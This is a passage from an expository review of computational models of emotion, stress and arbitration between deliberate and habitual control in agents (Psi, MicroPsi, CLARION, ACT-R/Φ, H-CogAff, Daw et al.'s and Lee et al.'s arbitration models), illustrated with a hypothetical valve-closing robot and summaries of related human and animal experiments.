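The motive with the highest product of need and expected success wins. Suppose the need for water is 0.8 and the need for fuel is 0.5. Psi has forgotten where the ponds are, so it estimates its chance of finding water at 0.3, but it remembers a field of sunflowers and estimates its chance of finding fuel at 0.7. Water gets 0.24 and fuel gets 0.35, so Psi heads for the sunflowers although it needs water more. When a puddle comes into view, the expected success for water rises to 0.9 and its product to 0.72, so Psi turns towards the puddle.

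Both needs stayed the same during this change of course. Expected success acted as a changing weight, multiplying the signal from each need by a number that depends on the situation. This makes Psi's rule a clearer case of dynamic weighting than the sum with constant coefficients, even though Dörner and colleagues call it expectancy times value. The rule also allows additional constant weights. They mention that a designer could give survival needs more weight than needs for information.

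The rule is winner-take-all, so it can miss a place that partly meets two needs, such as one with a small puddle and a few sunflowers. A competing motive must also exceed the current one by a threshold before it takes over, so that Psi does not turn around at every slight change in the products.

### Certainty and competence

Psi needs only water, fuel and undamaged bearings to keep running, but it survives better with two further needs, for *certainty* and *competence*. Certainty falls when something unexpected happens or when Psi cannot determine what to do. Competence falls when an action has no effect or when any need stays unmet. Like the other needs, these two work as tanks that drain and fill, but they also change how Psi does everything else.

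Low certainty makes Psi interrupt its current activity more often to check its surroundings. It then tends to explore whatever surprised it if its competence, which reflects its record of past successes, is still fairly high, but becomes more likely to retreat to places it knows if competence is low too.

A surprise affects Psi more strongly at first than it does later. If certainty is 0.9 and an unexpected event causes a lasting drop of 0.1, certainty first falls to 0.7 and then recovers to 0.8. This brief overshoot sharply raises activation and usually makes Psi stop what it was doing and attend to the event, which an observer would describe as a fright. This is Simon's interrupt with a graded trigger, since the size of the overshoot depends on how unexpected the event was. The overshoot fades by itself, so a single surprise does not keep interrupting Psi's response to it.

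Dörner and colleagues write that at very low certainty, Psi does almost nothing except scan for danger, and its behaviour loses all consistency. A valve robot built this way would need a lower bound on certainty, or a limit on how often it checks its surroundings, because it would encounter the most surprises in a room full of alarms.

### Urges, urgency and fixed weights: MicroPsi

The AI researcher Joscha Bach turned Psi theory into *MicroPsi*, an architecture for software agents and robots. Bach's (2015) overview diagrams show needs feeding a mechanism that selects motives, while a separate set of *modulators*, general settings such as arousal or level of detail, acts on planning and on the control of action. In this design, an emotion is a combination of modulator settings and active needs, and no single part of the program produces an emotion such as fear.

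MicroPsi separates *urge* and *urgency*, which Psi's rule combines. The urge is how strongly a need registers. In one version of the model, it equals the need's weight times the square of the shortfall. With a weight of 1, a battery at 90% produces an urge of 0.01, and a battery at 30% produces 0.49. Squaring gives small shortfalls little influence and lets large ones dominate. Urgency is how little time is left to act. It also follows a square as a deadline approaches, so if deadlines start to count ten minutes ahead, one that is two minutes away has an urgency of 0.64.

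The difference matters when a mild need has a brief opportunity. Suppose the robot's battery is at 60%, which gives an urge of only 0.16, but the charging bay closes in two minutes. An agent that chose by urge alone would keep working and run out of charge overnight. The choice of motive also depends on the chance of success, as in Psi, so an urgent need that the agent can do nothing about is not necessarily selected.

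Here too the weights are fixed. Bach, in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, gives each need a weight, a gain (how much a success satisfies it), a loss (how much a setback depletes it) and a decay (how fast it drains). These four numbers describe an agent's character, while its urges describe its current state. An agent whose needs for competence and certainty have high decay and high loss behaves anxiously, constantly seeking reassurance and overreacting to failure. An agent with high decay but high gain instead of high loss is curious, because it has to keep exploring and gets a lot of satisfaction when it does.

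Two valve robots with the same program may therefore react quite differently to the same fire, even though neither changes any weight during it. Bach had tried the personality model only in simple simulations with several agents, and he chose the settings by reasoning about the traits, so they are best read as a proposal. One weighting in the paper does vary from moment to moment, because signals of uncertainty count for more when they concern something that matters to the agent's current needs. The robot would give more weight to an unfamiliar noise from the valve than to one from the car park.

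### How arousal coarsens thinking

In Psi, the number and strength of the active motivators determine *activation*, the counterpart of arousal. For a steam engine, high activation means high steam pressure. Inside the program, higher activation also lowers the *resolution level*, the precision with which Psi compares one thing with another.

Psi relies on comparisons at almost every step. It compares its present surroundings with remembered ones to find a known route. If it finds none, it builds plans from single actions, compares their predicted results with the goal, and chooses the plan that comes closest. If planning fails, it resorts to trial and error. At a low resolution level, Psi treats similar things as identical. It may then conclude that an action will work because it worked in a roughly similar place, or that it has arrived when it is only nearby. Its plans become short and rough,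 and it takes risks that a closer comparison would have ruled out.

Dörner and colleagues open with such a case. Psi is thirsty and vaguely remembers a place with grass, a tree and perhaps a cave where there was water, but it cannot find a way there. Pressed by thirst, it thinks little and tries things out. It ends up below a crumbling cliff that it had learned to avoid, and falling stones damage it.

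Lowering the temperature, as described earlier, makes the agent follow its scores more strictly, whereas lowering the resolution level makes comparison coarser and changes the scores themselves. Suppose the valve robot has closed the valve nine-tenths of the way when the alarm sounds. At high resolution, its planner detects that the job is unfinished and gives staying a score of 8. At low resolution, the planner treats the valve as closed, and the score for staying drops to almost nothing. The robot leaves and records the job as done. As under Frijda's control precedence, the planner loses because its own score has dropped.

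Psi and MicroPsi differ on when thinking becomes coarser. In Psi, strong needs raise activation, which makes thinking coarser. In MicroPsi, a strong urge behind the current goal raises the level of detail, and urgency lowers it. Someone who is very hungry but has all afternoon to find a meal should therefore think coarsely according to Psi and carefully according to MicroPsi. An experiment that varied hunger and time pressure separately could test these predictions. MicroPsi's version seems more sensible for a machine, because a serious need that isn't pressing is a good reason to plan well.

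In Psi, low competence makes an agent hesitate and plan for longer, while high activation makes its plans shorter. An agent in trouble usually has both, so whether it hesitates or acts quickly depends on the settings. This may be true to life, since frightened people do both, but it makes the theory hard to refute. In *PSI*, Dörner and Güss (2013) restate the theory, reduce the list to five basic human needs and call the architecture formalised, but the many free settings remain a difficulty. Dörner's group adjusted them until the simulated agents behaved like people of different temperaments in the same task. With so many settings to adjust, a good fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a simpler model.

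The evidence for MicroPsi is similar. In one demonstration, its developers marked events such as successes and rejections in videos of actors, fed them into the model, and displayed the resulting needs and modulators as the videos ran. The dynamics looked plausible, but the developers did not regard this as a test of whether the model matches human psychology. The demonstration also did not test whether agents with these modulators make better decisions.

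### Drives that alter the weights themselves

In ASMO, an architecture in which a robot's processes compete for attention, drives alter the weights of those processes. For example, a low battery would increase the weight of the routine that looks for a charger.

In a single decision, a need that multiplies a routine's weight has the same effect as a stronger signal, but over several decisions the effects differ. Suppose a low battery triples the weight of the charging routine. If the robot glimpses a charger at the far end of the hall and the routine's signal is 0.3, its effective influence rises to 0.9. If no charger is in view, the signal is zero and the influence stays at zero, however low the battery gets. A need that only multiplies therefore makes the robot more responsive to opportunities but doesn't make it search for them.

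In Borotschnig's sum, by contrast, needs have their own term, so an empty battery adds to the score for searching even when nothing in the surroundings suggests a charger. As a result, the robot may set off with no prospect of success. Psi's rule avoids this by multiplying need by expected success. A designer can combine an added term with a weight, so that the need prompts the robot to search and the weight makes it more alert to chargers while it searches.

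Raised weights also amplify errors. If a reflection on a metal door produces a charger signal of 0.2, a robot with a full battery will ignore it. If a low battery triples the weight, the signal becomes 0.6, which may be enough to send the robot towards the door. People make the same kind of error when they are thirsty and see water on a hot road. Raising the weight is reasonable when following a false lead does little harm and missing a real chance does a lot, so the factor by which a drive raises a weight should depend on how harmful each error would be.

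### Is emotion a cheap shortcut?

All these designs rest on the hope that emotion saves time. Besides the evolutionary argument, Borotschnig cites two findings in support. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux distinguished a fast route for emotional reactions, through a brain region called the amygdala, from a slower one through the cortex. People with damage to the amygdala also often decide badly in tasks where they have to learn from emotional feedback over time. The second finding suggests that emotional signals are useful in decisions, but it does not show that they save time or that a machine would gain by copying them, since a machine may have other ways of learning from feedback.

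Even within the controller, the shortcut may not save time. Searching a memory for similar episodes takes time, and Borotschnig concedes that much of the advantage disappears if the search becomes a bottleneck. The 2025 pseudocode also estimates the outcome of every proposal, including the emotional ones, before it selects an action. The shortcut can still save time if these estimates are rough guesses from memory, but not if the robot has to simulate what happens next.

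A fast response is also of little use if it is wrong. Borotschnig warns that impulsive responses can be brittle in adversarial or highly dynamic settings, and that their success depends on regularities in the environment and on how well the agent generalises from past episodes. This follows fairly clearly from the mechanism, which relies on situations that look alike tending to turn out alike for its emotional labels to be useful. In a fast-changing setting, they stop doing so, and an adversary can make a dangerous situation look safe or a safe one look dangerous.

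Suppose the valve robot has left through the east door nine times without trouble, and each episode carries a label of +1. Builders then block the passage behind the door. The tenth time, the robot gets stuck, barely escapes, and stores a label of −1. If the controller averages the labels of similar episodes, the east door still scores 0.8, and the robot goes back to it at the next alarm. The planner, with a map showing the blocked passage, would have changed its route after one failure.

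Intensity can speed this up. If the bad episode carries a label of −10, the average drops to −0.1, and the robot starts to avoid the door at once. But it may keep avoiding the door for months after the builders have left, and avoid other doors that resemble it. Borotschnig expects strong labels to persist while the details of the episode fade, as they seem to in people. This has a drawback for a robot, which would need details such as the builders' barrier to tell that the danger has passed. Psychologists describe a similar problem between people, called *transference*, in which someone unknowingly carries the feelings from an old relationship into a new one because the new person resembles the old.

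An adversary who wants the valve left open could make the robot leave even more easily, by holding a heat gun to the sensor. The signal matches the pump-room fire, the old label returns, arousal lowers the selection temperature, and the robot almost certainly leaves. The planner could detect that one sensor reads 80 degrees while the other three read 20. In the 2025 design, though, the controller calls the planner only if time permits. This condition keeps the robot from deliberating too long in a real fire, but an intruder can exploit it because a faked emergency can make it seem that time has run out.

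Psi partly solves this problem, because surprises make it look around more often and more ready to explore, so the stuck robot would at least start checking doors. The emotional controller also learns from the difference between expected and actual outcomes, but only after acting, when the robot is already in the blocked passage.

A simpler safeguard would be to make the coefficient on memory, a_m, depend on how good the match is. If the closest remembered episode only loosely resembles the present one, or if similar episodes ended very differently, a_m should fall and the other sources should count for more. Lowering a_m from 0.4 to 0.1 for the hot room in the table gives WORK 0.32 and WITHDRAW 0.45. The robot still leans towards leaving, but the lead drops from 0.34 to 0.13, which is small enough for a quick look at the other three sensors to overturn. The published controller does not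 include this adjustment. The adjustment also would not catch an intruder who imitates the old fire closely, since the match would then be excellent.

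## How stress shifts control from explicit reasoning to automatic responses

In Borotschnig's controller, the agent either calls its planner or doesn't. CLARION, an architecture developed by Ron Sun and colleagues, instead chooses between explicit reasoning and automatic responses probabilistically. When a drive to avoid harm grows strong, explicit reasoning controls fewer of the agent's choices and automatic responses control more.

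### Two levels in CLARION

CLARION uses two levels to choose actions. The explicit level contains rules that the agent could put into words, such as "if the valve is open, keep turning". The implicit level is a neural network trained over many past trials, and its knowledge is not stored as rules that anyone can read. Both levels can propose an action for the same situation, although the explicit level often needs more time and several steps.

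CLARION can combine the proposals from its explicit and implicit levels, or it can pick one level at random, with a set probability, and use only that level's proposal. Suppose the valve robot's explicit level favours STAY and its implicit level favours FLEE, equally strongly, and a small loss of control lowers the explicit share from 0.60 to 0.53. If the robot adds the weighted scores and takes the higher total, it stays in both cases. If it picks a level at random, its chance of fleeing rises from 40% to 47%.

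Random selection works well when each decision stands alone. If closing the valve takes ten decisions in a row and the explicit share is 0.60, the chance that the explicit level makes all ten is 0.6%, so the robot would almost certainly interrupt the task at least once. A designer would have to make the selected level persist for a while. CLARION already does something similar for goals by giving the current goal a bonus when goals compete, which stops the agent from switching back and forth (Wilson, Sun and Lynch, 2012, *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*).

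Two further subsystems set the explicit share. The motivational subsystem calculates the strength of each drive:

drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The stimulus measures how relevant the situation is to the drive. The deficit can be a shortage, as with food, or a lasting sensitivity of the individual. For physical danger, Wilson, Sun and Lynch use a gain of 0.98 and no baseline. In a fire with a stimulus of 0.9, the danger drive is 0.44 for a robot with a sensitivity of 0.5 and 0.88 for one with a sensitivity of 1. The metacognitive subsystem then uses the drives to adjust the rest of the agent, including the temperature of its choices and the share of control given to explicit reasoning.

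### A simulation of control under social pressure

Wilson, Sun and Mathews proposed this mechanism in 2009 to explain why people perform worse under pressure. In *A Motivationally Based Computational Interpretation of Social Anxiety Induced Stereotype Bias* (2010), they tested it against data from an experiment by Lambert and colleagues (2003). In that experiment, 127 people saw a face for 200 milliseconds and then a gun or a tool for 100 milliseconds, and had 550 milliseconds to press the correct button.

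Lambert and colleagues told some participants that their answers would stay confidential and others that they would have to discuss their answers with the people in the room. The second group reported more anxiety and made more stereotyped errors, such as mistaking a tool for a gun after seeing a Black face.

Anxiety could have produced these errors by weakening control or by strengthening the stereotype. In the terms used for the valve robot, either a weight or a signal could have changed. To separate the two, Lambert and colleagues assumed that people answer correctly whenever control works. Let C be the probability that it works, and A the probability of answering "gun" when it fails. After a Black face:

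correct answers to guns = C + (1 − C) × A

errors on tools = (1 − C) × A

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C, and dividing the error rate by 1 − C gives A. Control (C) was 0.60 in the private group and 0.53 in the public group, while A after a Black face was 0.56 in both. The stereotype was therefore no stronger in the public group, but it influenced responses more because control was lower. The formula gives error rates on tools of 22% in private and 26% in public.

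In the simulation, the explicit level had rules that identified guns and tools correctly. Wilson and colleagues trained the implicit network on 500,000 examples in which a Black face came with a gun about 56% of the time and a white face about half the time. The relevant drive was "honour", the drive to obey social norms. Its strength, d, depended on the group and on each agent's predisposition to anxiety, x, which ran from 0 to 5:

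private group: d = tanh(0.12x)

public group: d = tanh(0.36x)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off towards 1. The drive then set the explicit share:

explicit share = 0.58 + 0.2d − 0.38d²

For three agents, the equations give these shares:

| Predisposition to anxiety | Explicit share, private | Explicit share, public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 53% |
| 5 | 58% | 43% |

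Expecting to discuss the answers barely affects a calm agent but reduces an anxious agent's explicit control by about a quarter. The share of trials in which the agent follows its explicit rules peaks at 61%, when the drive is fairly weak, and never falls below 40%, even for the most anxious agent. Under enough stress, automatic responses therefore decide most trials in this model, but never more than 60%.

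Wilson and colleagues ran 128 agents through the same 384 trials that the participants had completed. After a Black face, the agents mistook 24.7% of tools for guns, compared with 24% for people. After a white face, the figures were 21.9% and 22%. The agents' estimates of control, about 0.60 and 0.52, were also close to the participants'.

The fit is good, but much of it comes from settings based on human data. Wilson and colleagues took the bias of the implicit network from the human estimates, and they gave the two groups different drive curves because Lambert and colleagues had found that the public setting reduced control only in anxious people. Once C and A are near the human values, the error rates follow from the two formulas above. The simulation shows that the explanation is complete enough to run and to reproduce the results, which a verbal theory can't do, but it is weak evidence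 that people's minds contain such a curve.

The experiment also hardly tests the rising part of the curve, where a little anxiety improves control, because the gain is only three percentage points. *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, a set of teaching slides by Wilson, Helie and Sun, shows a curve of the same shape but labels it as the probability of using the implicit level. An engineer who combined that label with the numbers from the simulation would build an agent that reasons most when it is most anxious.

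### When less reasoning helps

DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) define choking as performing below one's actual abilities because of pressure to do well. There are two main theories of why it happens. According to the distraction theory, pressure takes up attention that explicit strategies need. According to the explicit-monitoring theory, pressure makes people watch a practised skill too closely, as when a golfer starts thinking about wrist angle. The falling explicit share in the simulation fits the distraction theory.

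If pressure reduces explicit reasoning, it should improve performance on tasks where explicit reasoning hurts it. *Choking and Excelling Under Pressure* tested this with two nearly identical learning tasks. One required people to learn a rule, and the other required them to combine several kinds of information into an overall judgement, where looking for a rule would hurt performance. Pressure lowered performance on the first task and raised it on the second.

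A change in the explicit share can produce both results. Suppose the share falls from 61% to 43%. If the rules are right 95% of the time and the automatic responses 60%, overall accuracy drops from 81% to 75%. If the two accuracies are swapped, overall accuracy rises from 74% to 80%. A theory in which stress makes people worse at everything would not easily explain the improvement on the second task.

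The explicit-monitoring theory requires the share of explicit processing to rise under pressure, which the curve also allows as long as the drive is weak. *A Mechanistic Account of Stress-Induced Performance Degradation* (Wilson and Sun, 2020) combines elements of the existing theories in this way. However, the model can then fit either result, unless researchers measure the strength of the drive separately instead of inferring it from performance. The mechanism is not limited to fear. *The Effects of Performance Motivation* (Brooks, Wilson and Sun, 2012) uses CLARION to explain how assigned goals affect performance in an air traffic control task.

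### Utility, noise and memory in ACT-R

Behaviour in ACT-R, another widely used architecture, comes from if-then rules that compete to fire one at a time, not from a choice between an explicit and an implicit level. Each rule has a *utility*, a number learned from past rewards, to which the architecture adds random noise. The chance that a rule fires follows the softmax formula, with the amount of noise acting as the temperature. Stress or affect can influence this competition through the utilities, the noise, or the memories that the rules retrieve.

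Dancy extended ACT-R with simulated physiology and basic affect, and named the result ACT-R/Φ. Dancy and Schwartz, in *A computational cognitive-affective model of decision-making*, used it to model a gambling task. After each outcome, the model moves a rule's utility part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

new utility = old utility + learning rate × (reward − old utility)

reward = outcome − delay + log(SEEKING) − log(FEAR)

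SEEKING and FEAR are the current values of two affective systems, one for approaching rewards and one for threats. When they are equal, they cancel out. When FEAR is twice SEEKING, the reward drops by ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose the valve robot's TURN-VALVE rule has a utility of 5.0, which its usual rewards keep steady, and its LEAVE rule has a utility of 4.8. With a learning rate of 0.2, two turns of the valve at that level of fear lower TURN-VALVE to 4.75, just below LEAVE. The utility stays there after the fear passes, until better experiences raise it. The change is therefore learned, whereas CLARION's explicit share recovers as soon as the drive weakens.

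Dancy and Schwartz tested the model on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money overall. Whenever a player drew from a bad deck, the screen flashed a picture for 17 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. Of the three groups of 31 players, one got negative pictures such as snakes, one got neutral pictures, and one got positive pictures. The score was the number of draws from good decks minus the number from bad decks.

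Under the reward formula, a frightening picture after a bad draw should teach players to avoid that deck, so the negative group should do best. Instead, the negative group had the lowest average score over a hundred cards (−0.4), followed by the neutral group (1.9) and the positive group (5.8). Among women the order was reversed, in line with the formula. But the overall differences between the groups were far from significant (p = 0.4), so the experiment didn't establish that the pictures had any effect for the model to explain.

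All groups improved with practice, and the model reproduced this general trend. Its fit was 0.94 for the neutral group, 0.81 for the positive group and 0.56 for the negative group, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was less accurate in absolute terms, typically missing the human scores by 2.7 points when the averages for each block of twenty cards ranged only from −4.2 to 4.0. People did worse in the fourth block, while the model kept improving until the fifth, when it began to run out of cards in the decks it chose most often. The model is useful mainly for showing specifically where affect could enter a decision.

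Increasing the noise instead moves the odds towards even, whichever rule is ahead, as a higher softmax temperature does. If LEAVE were ahead, more noise would make the robot stay more often. Noise can therefore explain why stressed people make more mistakes, but it can't explain why the mistakes go in the direction of habit.

The third route changes which memories are retrieved. In ACT-R, each memory has an activation level, and the most active memory is usually the one retrieved. *A core-affect model of decision making in simple and complex tasks* (Larue, Hough and Juvina, 2017) adds two terms to this level. One is the memory's valuation, which reflects past rewards and can be negative. The other is its arousal, which is the absolute value of the valuation and counts twice as much. A memory with a valuation of +1 therefore gains 3 points of activation, and one with −1 gains 1 point. The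 robot would retrieve its memory of the pump-room fire more readily than that of an uneventful day, and its planner would start from more alarming facts.

Affect of this kind can also help when there is too much to remember. Larue and colleagues modelled an experiment in which people chose the best of four cars after seeing four or twelve features of each, some good and some bad. Some participants concentrated on the details and others on their feelings. With twelve features, those who followed their feelings made significantly better choices.

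The model does the same because, in the detail condition, it has to store 48 separate facts about the four cars and then count the good ones, and it loses some of them before it finishes. In the feeling condition, each rating only raises or lowers the valuation of one of four car memories, and the model picks the car that is easiest to recall. However, Larue and colleagues programmed a separate strategy for each condition, so the model shows why switching to feelings can help when memory is overloaded but has no mechanism for making the switch.

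### Alarms in H-CogAff

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, treats loss of control as an interruption. H-CogAff, his design for a humanlike mind, has three layers that run at the same time. The reactive layer responds to events without comparing alternatives. The deliberative layer generates possible actions and compares their expected results. The third layer monitors the agent's thinking and tries to direct it, for example by detecting that the deliberative layer keeps repeating the same steps.

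An alarm system receives signals from all three layers and can redirect each of them. It works much like Simon's interrupt but can act in more places. In a hot room, it could simultaneously stop the robot's wheels, set the planner to looking for exits and drop the valve from the list of current tasks. It has to rely on recognising patterns to be fast enough, so it will sometimes react to a welding torch as if it were a fire.

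Sloman uses the layers to distinguish three kinds of emotion. Being startled by a bang mainly involves the reactive layer, and worrying about what might go wrong tomorrow involves the deliberative one. In the third kind, people partly lose control of their own thoughts. A grieving person, for example, decides to work but keeps thinking about the person who died. An agent can lose control in this sense only if it has a layer that tries to direct its thinking.

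Work by Sloman and Luc Beaudoin adds something closer to a weight by giving each new motive a degree of *insistence*. A motive reaches the deliberative layer only if its insistence exceeds a threshold, which can rise when the agent is busy with something important. A surgeon, for example, might not notice being hungry until the operation is over. Insistence measures how well a motive gets attention, which is separate from how important it is, so a dripping tap can be much more insistent than a tax deadline.

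H-CogAff is a framework for thinking about designs. It has no standard equations like those in the CLARION simulation, so it is hard to test against data such as the error rates in the gun and tool task.

### Affective force

In all these models, explicit reasoning loses control of behaviour because it is used less or is disrupted. Research on behaviour change deals with a different case, in which people reason well, reach the right conclusion and then act against it. A smoker can know the risks, have a plan for quitting and still accept a cigarette at a party.

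The psychologist Ron Borland developed CEOS theory to explain why such changes are hard to maintain. It distinguishes an executive system, which reasons in words and sets goals, from an operational system, which produces behaviour from moment to moment. A goal needs *affective force*, enough motivational strength at the moment of action to outweigh the competing impulse. A decision to quit smoking that had plenty of force at the doctor's surgery on Monday may have very little at a party on Saturday, when a cigarette is within reach.

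The valve robot would have the same problem if its task list gave closing the valve a priority of 9 out of 10, but that priority added only 2 points to the score for staying. Raising the priority to 10 would not help unless it also raised the score. A designer could instead refresh the goal at critical moments, for example by having the planner recalculate the damage from a leak whenever the alarm sounds. People trying to quit do something similar when they decide in advance what to think about when a craving comes.

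This leads to a different prediction from CLARION's. If stress reduces the explicit share, less reasoning should go into a stressed agent's choices. If stress weakens the force of its goals, the agent could reason as long and as soundly as ever but act differently. A record of the robot's planning would help to tell the two apart. If the explicit share had fallen, the planner would have had no part in the decision to leave. If the goals had weakened, the planner's output would have recommended staying until the moment the robot left.

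### What an observer can read

The models also differ in what they would reveal to an engineer whose robot has just walked out and left the valve open:

| Model | Before the robot acts | After it has acted |
|---|---|---|
| CLARION | The probability that the explicit level will decide | Which level decided |
| ACT-R | The utility of each rule and the amount of noise | Which rule fired |
| H-CogAff | The insistence of each motive and the threshold, if the designer included them | That the alarm interrupted the valve task |
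| Affective force | Nothing, unless the designer can measure the force of the goal | That the robot acted against its goal |

CLARION's explicit share is the easiest to interpret. If it were 43%, the engineer would know in advance that the robot would probably act automatically, but would also have to test the implicit network to predict what it would do. ACT-R's utilities show which action is likely, but a low utility for turning the valve could come from fear, a long delay before the reward or a series of bad outcomes. An interruption in H-CogAff is easy to spot in a log, but by then the robot has already changed what it was doing.

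Researchers can't measure any of these quantities directly in people. Lambert and colleagues needed hundreds of trials per person to estimate how often control worked, and researchers can infer little about any single answer from such estimates. Their formulas imply that people in the public group correctly identified about 74% of the tools shown after a Black face. By the same formulas, control had failed in more than a quarter of those correct answers, and the automatic response happened to be right.

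## How reliability sets the weights, and the evidence from people

In CLARION, the share given to explicit reasoning depends on the strength of a drive, regardless of how well that reasoning is working. Other models give more influence to whichever system has been predicting more accurately. If builders have moved half the walls in the chemical plant, the valve robot's planner will often be wrong about where a corridor leads, and the robot should rely on the planner less until its map is up to date.

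### Control goes to the more certain system

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) applied this principle to model-based and model-free control. Both systems estimate the chance that an action will eventually lead to a reward, but they go wrong in different ways.

The model-based system learns which action leads to which situation and searches forward through the possibilities. One new observation about a situation can immediately change the value of every action that might lead to it, so this system learns a lot from little experience. But each step of the search adds some error, because a brain or computer with limited capacity has to skip branches. The model-free system avoids this error by looking up a stored value. It learns more slowly, though, because it corrects each stored value using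 the stored value of whatever comes next, so a reward takes many repetitions to affect the values of the early steps.

Each system also tracks its uncertainty about each value as a variance. For every action, the agent uses the estimate with the lower variance, and then applies softmax to the results. Suppose the valve robot's planner values turning the valve at 0.8 with a variance of 0.01, and its stored value is 0.5 with a variance of 0.03. The robot uses 0.8 because that estimate has the lower variance. Daw and colleagues mention that an agent could instead average the two estimates according to their certainty. If the robot weighted each estimate by one over its variance, the planner would get a weight of 0.75 and the combined value would be 0.725.

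Uncertainty here is different from risk. If the robot knows that a valve jams exactly half the time, turning it is risky, but the robot is certain about the odds.

The theory's main support comes from experiments with rats. Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever and then collect food from a tray. After training, they make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rats eat their fill, and test whether the rats still press. No food arrives during the test, so the rats can't learn anything new about the food. A rat that plans should press less, because it can work out that pressing leads to food it no longer wants, while a rat that relies on a stored value should keep pressing, because that value doesn't record which food it came from.

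After a food is devalued, moderately trained rats press less for it, while extensively trained rats press about as often as before. But if rats have learned two actions for two different foods, they press less for the devalued food even after extensive training. Daw and colleagues reproduced this pattern in simulations. Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain than the stored values because the planner learns faster. With long training, the stored values become more certain than the planner's estimates, which are limited by errors in its search. With two actions and two foods, the same amount of experience has to cover more possibilities, so the stored values remain less certain than the planner's estimates.

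Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits, still respond to the food's value after long training. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex, by contrast, makes rats ignore it after only moderate training.

Daw and colleagues built the theory to explain known results, and they aimed to match the general pattern rather than exact numbers. In their theory, both systems pursue the same goal, and the habit takes over when it is likely to be more accurate. This differs from accounts in which an impulse spoils a good plan. The habit can still cause trouble when the goal changes. For example, a robot that has closed the same valve thousands of times might close it again after the operators have decided to leave it open.

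### A weight that follows prediction errors

Tracking a full variance for every action takes a lot of computation, and arbitration has to be quick. *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, 2014) instead uses a running record of each system's recent errors. The planner's errors are *state prediction errors*, which occur when an action leads somewhere unexpected, and the stored-value system's errors are reward prediction errors. A system with few recent errors counts as reliable.

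Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, write the rule for the weight as:

dP/dt = a(1 − P) − bP

P is the weight on planning, and 1 − P is the weight on stored values. Weight moves towards planning at rate a, which falls as the stored values become more reliable, and away from planning at rate b, which falls as the planner becomes more reliable. The agent then adds the two systems' weighted values for each action and applies softmax to the sums.

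P stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at P = a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 per trial, P settles at 0.75. The gap to that level shrinks by 63% every 1/(a + b) trials, which is 2.5 trials here. If the robot's P starts at 0.20, it reaches 0.55 after 2.5 trials, 0.68 after 5 and 0.74 after 10.

When the builders move the walls, the planner's errors raise b to 0.6, and P falls toward 0.33 with a time constant of 1.1 trials. It drops from 0.75 to 0.40 within two trials. The robot can therefore lose much of its confidence in the plan after a couple of wrong turns, although a designer could slow this by averaging errors over a longer period.

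The ratio of the two rates determines where the weight settles, and their sum determines how fast it gets there. If both systems have worked well for months, both rates may be low, say 0.03 and 0.01. The weight still settles at 0.75, but with a time constant of 25 trials. Two robots that currently have the same weight can respond to the next change at quite different speeds.

### Planning when a task is uncertain or complex

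Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 24 adults, 22 of them in a brain scanner. Participants made two choices in a row to win silver, red or blue tokens. The value of each colour changed on every trial, so a good planner would keep changing route. In some blocks of trials, a choice led to its usual next screen 90% of the time, and in others only 50%, which made planning much less useful. The second choice offered either two or four options, so there were four conditions, combining two levels of uncertainty with two of complexity.

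Kim and colleagues found that people planned more when they had more options, as long as the transitions were fairly predictable. When uncertainty and complexity were both high, people relied on stored values instead. The researchers had expected extra options to overload the planner.

To see how complexity could produce this, the team compared 117 versions of the model. In the best one, going from two to four options doubles a. With the earlier rates of 0.3 and 0.1, this would raise the settled weight on planning from 0.75 to 0.86. Doubling a never lowers P, whatever b is, so complexity could not have caused the shift away from planning this way. In the model, the shift has to come from the systems' prediction errors, which also affect a and b.

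In the same version, extra options also double the softmax temperature. Someone facing four options might therefore plan more but choose less consistently, so erratic choices on the harder trials would not show that they had stopped planning.

The values of P come from the fitted model, and Kim and colleagues caution that they illustrate how the model works and don't directly measure people's behaviour. A separate score compared each choice with that of an ideal planner who knew the whole task. Uncertainty and its interaction with complexity both strongly affected this score. Simulated planners scored higher than simulated habit learners in all four conditions, which makes the score a reasonable proxy for planning.

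The experiment has two other limits. Conditions changed every few trials to make shifts easier to detect, so weights may move more slowly in everyday life. The complexity condition made the task harder for both systems, because extra options also give the model-free system less practice with each one.

The brain scans fit the reliability account. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobe, correlated with the reliability of both systems, and most closely with that of whichever was more reliable at the time. Adding complexity to the model improved its match with this activity. These correlations don't show whether the region sets the weight or responds to it.

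Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, later used the same equation to study obsessive-compulsive disorder. They compared 30 patients with 30 healthy people on a similar two-step task. The patients relied more on stored values, and in the model, this came from greater uncertainty in their planning. The model with arbitration fitted better than planning or stored values alone. This is good evidence that people mix the two, but weaker evidence that the weight changes, because a constant mixture would also have fitted better than either system alone if people used both.

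The effort of planning may shift the weight, as well as uncertainty about the environment. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, a recent study with a robotic maze, found that people shifted from planning to stored values over repeated trials, whether they had to explore the maze by touch or could see the whole layout from the start. The study attributes this shift to the effort of planning. That is plausible, but the original theory also allows for a shift in a fully visible maze, because searching even a perfect map introduces errors, while stored values improve with practice. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how accurate people's plans were.

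### Reflexes and controllability

The valve robot's conflict between fleeing and staying resembles the conflict between another pair of systems, the Pavlovian and the instrumental. A *Pavlovian response* is a built-in tendency to approach signs of reward and to hold back from or avoid signs of harm, whether or not this helps. An *instrumental* action is one the agent has learned because of its results. In an experiment by Hershberger, chicks had to walk away from a cup of food to get it, because the cup moved off as they approached. They struggled to learn this and kept walking towards the cup.

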